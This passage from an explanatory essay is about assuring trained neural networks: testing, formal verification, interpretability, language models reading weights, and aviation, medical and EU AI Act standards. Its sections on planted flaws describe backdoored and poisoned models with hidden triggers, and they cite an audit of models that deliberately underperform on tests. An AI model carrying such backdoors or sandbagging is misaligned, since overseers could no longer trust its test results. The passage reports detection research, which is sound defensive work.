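The calculation doesn't involve the number of weights or the length of any program. In the earlier example of a generalization bound, a hospital model with a description of only 10,000 bits misread 3% of its million training images and might misread up to 8.9% of new ones. If the hospital instead tests the finished model on a million new X-rays and it misreads 3% of them, the same formula, with the description length set to zero, limits the true error rate to about 3.2%, however complex the model is. The description length mattered before because training had chosen the weights to fit the training images, whereas the new images had no influence on the weights.

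Both results hold only if each trial is a random draw from the same source as future use. This condition is easy to meet for microgpt because it takes no input, so a test is exactly like ordinary use. If a website let visitors type the first three letters of a name, the 3 million test names would provide little evidence about how the model completes the beginnings that visitors chose.

If the hospital's model makes no mistakes on 3,000 X-rays, its error rate is below about 0.1%. But if only 30 of those images show healthy patients from the emergency ward's scanner, the error rate for such patients could be as high as about 10%. The testers might never count these images separately, because they have no reason to suspect the scanner. If a backdoor makes a model write gibberish only after a certain phrase, testing it on a billion prompts without that phrase won't reveal the backdoor.

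It also takes 3 billion trials to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses. The testing has to start again after retraining, because even a new seed can change a model's rare behavior.

### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover inputs that no tester has tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 small networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score. The paper proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

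Each property had to be stated as exact limits on the inputs and outputs. One property applies when another aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that situation, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500.

The nodes in these networks use a function named ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a network with two such nodes calculates

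output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method, bound propagation, works out a range for each node in turn. Both nodes lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2, which isn't good enough. The method overestimates because it ignores the fact that the two nodes can't both be positive. The remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, the second node is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first node is 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

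Each of the 45 networks has 300 nodes of this kind. In the worst case, a tool would have to consider both possibilities for every node, or 2^300 cases (about 2 × 10^90). In practice, Katz and colleagues found that their method could ignore many of the nodes.

### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. But nobody knows a method that can quickly decide, for every such network, whether a counterexample exists. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a wide range of other problems that have no known fast solution.

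Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so "not C" becomes 1 − C. A ReLU node then helps to calculate

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network does this for every condition and adds up the results. With 50 conditions, its output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) To prove that the output always stays below 50, someone would have to prove that the puzzle can't be solved.

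Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns methods that work in every case, and particular networks may be easy to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organize this annual contest for verification tools, report results for 100 networks built from puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Four of the tools settled all 100 networks.

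### What verification tools can handle now

The tools have improved a lot. In 2017, checks on the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each check had a limit of about two minutes, and three tools settled all 186 checks.

The main part of the competition had 3,373 claims about networks that ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the claims and found counterexamples to another 1,182, which left about 6% unsettled. The table gives its results for some of the networks.

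| What the networks do | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sort small photos, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognize traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sort small photos into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
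| Sort larger photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to the difficulty. The claims about VGG-16 concern slight changes to one particular photo, in some cases to a single pixel. When the input can vary so little, most nodes probably stay on the same side of zero, so a tool rarely has to split the problem into cases. The transformers are far smaller but contain more complicated operations, although their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. (Another tool, ACT, settled all 200 claims about them.)

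Proofs about language are further from reach. The competition came closest with two networks of about 4,000 weights each, one of which recognizes when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only how the networks process those numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims about these networks but disproved 662 of them, so many of the networks' answers were less stable than their developers wanted.

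Verification tools are complicated programs that can give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its numbers when it runs, so a property that only just holds in theory may fail in practice. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check. People would then have to trust only the checking program, which could be much smaller than the tool, in keeping with the principle of economy of mechanism.

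A larger obstacle is that a full specification is hard to write. The hospital can state in numbers that a tiny change to the pixels mustn't change the diagnosis, but its model could satisfy this for every image and still rely on the scanner.

### Working out what the parts do

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network reaches its answers, which could expose a fault nobody thought to test for. This is difficult partly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In one image network, for example, the same neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

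Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the network easier to examine by changing how they trained it. At each step, their program sets all but the largest weights to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during training, until in the sparsest networks only about one weight in 1,000 is left and each neuron has just a few connections. They trained small language models this way on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit for the same task in an ordinary network with the same loss.

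One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the attention mechanism uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which closing mark the network predicts.

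To check this, the researchers replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value, and the network could still do the task. When they removed only the nodes in the circuit, the network's performance collapsed.

Understanding a second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a failure. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets, so the network has to track how many brackets are open. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but in 40 tokens they average 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to print too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. A tester could also have found this by trying long lists, but understanding the circuit gave a reason to try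 them.

The researchers explained only three circuits in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to build or fully explain the most capable models in this way, and accept that these models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

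The rule that removes small weights adds very little to the length of the training program, yet it makes parts of the finished network readable. How easy a model is to inspect therefore depends partly on choices its developers make in the code, though so far making it easier takes extra computation. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

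Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than many researchers thought. A neuron can respond to several things, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the neurons' activity into clearer components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the original neurons give an equally sparse description, and used them directly to trace circuits. With this approach, examiners might not need to check whether a second network describes the first one accurately.

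### Can a language model read the weights?

Language models might be able to read a list of weights, even though people can't. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a small network had learned to do from its weights alone.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, repeated the test. The researchers showed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that play simple video games, three times each, and both models named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than guessing, so the answers came from the weights.

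Most of the information was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a particular square of the game's 10 × 10 board. In a simple plot of the weights' sizes, a person can see the row where the paddle moves in Breakout, or the maze in Pac-Man. To test whether Astra could find more than this, the researchers trained networks on three games that were not in the original test. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand still to hit it. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the moving hazards but did not identify the ship as their source, which is the kind of detail an auditor would need to know.

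Astra can also write a network directly, without training, and such networks are much easier to read. Its network for Breakout has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Astra and Claude each translated this network back into a Python program without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations the researchers tried. A network with the same architecture that learns the game by training uses nearly all of its weights and contains no such program to recover. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network is readable.

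Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 image networks with about 125,000 weights and found that it was good at arithmetic but poor at identifying what the networks' outputs meant. From averages stored in one network, Claude correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. But it mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognizes animals, and labeled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a network trained on a famous collection of photos, Claude still saw which outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the collection's usual order and got all nine pairs that it interpreted wrong. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once. Claude also had no tools, and a model that could write and run code might do better.

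### Finding a planted flaw

Goworek and colleagues also tried a task closer to a real audit. They trained small language models, each with 190 million weights, and poisoned some of them so that they wrote gibberish after a certain phrase. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files, and had to say which was poisoned without running any code.

| Planted flaw | Correct answers | Found the trigger or the behavior |
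|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, with poisoned text throughout training | 10 of 10 | never |
| Gibberish, with poisoned text only at the end | 7 of 10 | never |
| A malicious personality, such as always lying | 23 of 32 | never |
| A hidden trigger for malicious links or refusals | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort | never |

The last two rows come from a different test, in which Astra compared two small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior. Guessing would give a score of at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six, so only the first and third rows are good evidence of an ability. In the first row, Astra had noticed that a few rare tokens had been trained in only one of the models, probably because they appeared in the gibberish, but it mistook them for the trigger.

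Access to the training data might have helped. The poisoned documents all contain the same odd phrase followed by gibberish, so an auditor who knew from the weights that something was wrong could search the data for such a phrase. This would be much easier than screening trillions of tokens for every possible problem. It is similar to using data attribution after a doctor has noticed a wrong diagnosis.

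More access to a model doesn't always lead auditors to the right answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind exercise in which auditors had to say which of five models would deliberately underperform on tests. They classified one model correctly using testing and internal measurements, and two when they could also train the models.

Cryptographic results show that inspecting the weights can't rule out every planted flaw. A complete check of the training run protects better against some of these flaws, but the auditor would still have to make sure the declared data and code didn't contain them.

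## What do existing safety standards examine, the process or the product?

Aviation engineers have argued about how to check software since the early 1980s, when the industry published its first software standard, DO-178. They can draw confidence from how the software was made, which is called process assurance, or from examining the software itself, which is called product assurance. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) classifies tests and mathematical proofs as evidence about the product, and programmers' qualifications and adherence to coding rules as evidence about the process.

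### How authorities approve aircraft software

Holloway writes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that the current edition of the standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and has the same purpose as the previous one, DO-178B. The standard sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. DO-178B describes 66 objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing them to the code and tests. Developers must meet all 66 at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D.

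Many of the objectives involve testing, so the standard does partly examine the product. But none of them requires a measured failure rate, although authorities want a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby explains where this number may come from. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures each, there are 100 kinds of failure, and each must happen less than once in a billion hours if none is to be expected in that time.

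Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. Rushby points out in *Aircraft Software Certification* that a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The rule of three would require three times that long without a failure.

### What a good process proves

The target is a failure rate, but the evidence concerns whether the code follows its requirements, and for more dangerous software the authorities ask for more of that evidence. Rushby calls this a conundrum. In *Scientific Certification*, he sums up the critics' complaint as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He adds that there is little evidence about which activities work, or that doing more of them is better. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C and found it hard to see why the required evidence should support the claims.

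Some industries ask developers to write out the whole argument in a safety case, which the first section called an assurance case. This doesn't always help. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

Defenders of process evidence rightly reply, as Rushby does, that test results are useless unless records show that the version on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests. Neural networks need such records too, because two files of weights can look alike but behave differently.

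They can also point to the safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service. He partly credited factors outside the standard, including thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and aircraft designs that change slowly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software was following a dangerous specification. DO-178C offers little protection against this, because it relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right.

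The most interesting defense answers the conundrum directly. Bev Littlewood and others suggested that evidence of correctness supports a different claim, that the software may have no faults at all. Software without faults never fails, so

P(failure) = P(there is a fault) × P(failure, if there is a fault)

Suppose careful development makes engineers 99.9% confident that a program has no faults, and tests show that a faulty version would fail at most once in 10,000 hours. The probability of failure in any hour is then at most 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million. Better evidence about the development process lowers the first factor, the probability that the program has a fault, so it can justify trusting the program in more dangerous uses.

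This argument doesn't help with most trained networks. The hospital's X-ray model misreads 3% of new images, so the probability that it has a fault is 1, however carefully its developers trained it. The formula then adds nothing to the failure rate found by testing. The argument could still work for a small network that somebody has proved correct for every input, but few networks have such a proof.

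### Why the old standard doesn't fit neural networks

DO-178C also assumes that people can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this isn't possible with a neural network, because nobody can say which weights implement which requirement.

A standard measure of how thoroughly software has been tested also fails for neural networks. Suppose an alarm sounds if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they must include a low aircraft with its wheels down. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100% on measures of this kind while revealing almost nothing about the network.

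### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a replacement it calls learning assurance. Learning assurance is meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model works well enough on new inputs. The table follows the guidance EASA published in March 2024.

| Step | What the developer must do | What this checks |
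|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | Set ranges for things like weather, height and camera blur | The intended use |
| Prepare the data | Record its origin, check the labels and coverage, and split it into separate sets for training, validation and testing | The data |
| Train | Document the architecture, loss, settings, starting weights, hardware and loss curves, and show that the training is reproducible | The training |
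| Test the trained model | Measure it on the test data, then try noise, bad weather, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks | The model |
| Install it | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer and test it again there | The model in its final form |
| Review the checks | Confirm that the data and tests covered all the operating conditions | The data and the model |

To judge whether data is complete, EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. Three conditions, each split into five ranges, give 125 boxes, which a developer can fill, but 20 conditions give about 95 trillion. EASA accepts that this judgment usually takes a lot of expert work and has to be made case by case.

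EASA also lists common sources of error, including data from a single source and differences between the cameras used in development and in operation. A hospital that followed this list would have a reason to compare its scanners before any doctor noticed a wrong diagnosis. It would still have to count the images for each combination of scanner and diagnosis, because the total for each scanner could look adequate.

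During training, the developer must study how much small changes to the data or different random starting weights affect the result. EASA also asks for a generalization bound, but it notes that the bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now it suggests calculating a bound from a large test set. The developer has to examine the product here because the theory about training isn't strong enough.

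Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA focuses on the fixed model that goes into the aircraft and prefers that developers rely as little as possible on the training environment. Developers who want credit for the software and hardware they used for training must show that these are reliable.

The rules for models trained by someone else show the priorities most clearly. A developer who buys a finished model doesn't have to set requirements for its training, and can use the supplier's documents to meet several other training objectives. The developer must still test how the model performs on the aircraft's computer, how it responds to noise and how it performs in bad conditions.

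EASA does consider training relevant. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it." In the same paper, EASA also asks how the developer has verified the model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, even with evidence about both training and verification, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B.

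### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's guidance isn't yet binding. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that in September EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal was due to apply the first to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may work without a person present.

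The industry is writing its own standard, a joint project of the European body EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324, and the American body SAE, which calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Material on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for anything more critical.

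The dispute over process and product has come up again in this committee. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model rather than how the deployed model performs. The FAA wants each developer to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behavior outside the intended conditions, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

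In the meantime, the FAA works case by case. Collins Aerospace has a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The FAA and Collins chose this level D function so they could work out what evidence to use at low risk. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the network complies with the regulations. The FAA still looked at the training, despite its concern about too much process evidence.

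### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

Medical device regulation comes closest to approving a process. A company that retrains a medical model may need new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. To avoid a separate application for each change, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance.

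The plan has three parts, which Federal Register (2024) lists in its notice of an earlier version:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's X-ray model wants to retrain it every six months with images from new scanners. Its plan would state which scanners it may add, how it will collect and label the images, how it will retrain the model, and which tests the new version must pass. For example, the model might have to detect at least 90% of pneumonia cases on each type of scanner, in images it wasn't trained on. The company would run these tests after every retraining. If a version passed, the company could release it without asking the FDA again, but the plan wouldn't permit the release of a version that detected only 85% on one type of scanner.

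The FDA thus reviews the retraining procedure once rather than each model it produces. But the procedure has to include validation of each new model, so approving it doesn't replace testing. The plan doesn't cover every change the company might want to make. The guidance explains when a change still requires a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

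### What EU law requires for general-purpose models

Aircraft and medical devices have a stated purpose that testers can test them against. The EU's AI Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which people use for purposes that nobody listed in advance.

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and on the results of its evaluation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Annex XI lists what this must contain. It includes:

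- the architecture and the number of weights
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- what the developers designed the model to optimize
- the type and origin of the data, how the developers selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases
- the computation used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption

Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. For most models, the Act requires them to report their test results but doesn't prescribe particular tests.

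The duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it behave dangerously. The amount of computation used in training therefore helps determine which finished models need the most testing.

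A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its transparency chapter provides a form for recording facts about training. Its safety chapter covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers who sign the code agree to test their most powerful models for these dangers and usually to have independent evaluators test them too. The testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behavior. A developer who had fine-tuned a model on insecure code could fill in the form accurately without suspecting any wider change in the model's behavior, but a few open-ended questions might reveal one.

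### Whether training evidence is ever enough

None of these regimes accepts evidence about training as sufficient on its own for the models it regulates most strictly. The AI Act comes closest with ordinary general-purpose models, for which it mostly requires documents, but it doesn't treat those documents as proof that a model is safe. EASA may accept a supplier's documents in place of much of the evidence about training, but it has no similar rule letting good training records replace tests of the installed model.

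None of these standards gives credit for a short training program. Annex XI requires the number of weights and the amount of computation, and a developer could halve the code without changing either. EASA does see an advantage in simpler types of model, which are usually easier to train and explain, and it allows developers to choose one if it is accurate enough. A short training program could still save developers some work, since they would have less code to check when showing that the training software is reliable.
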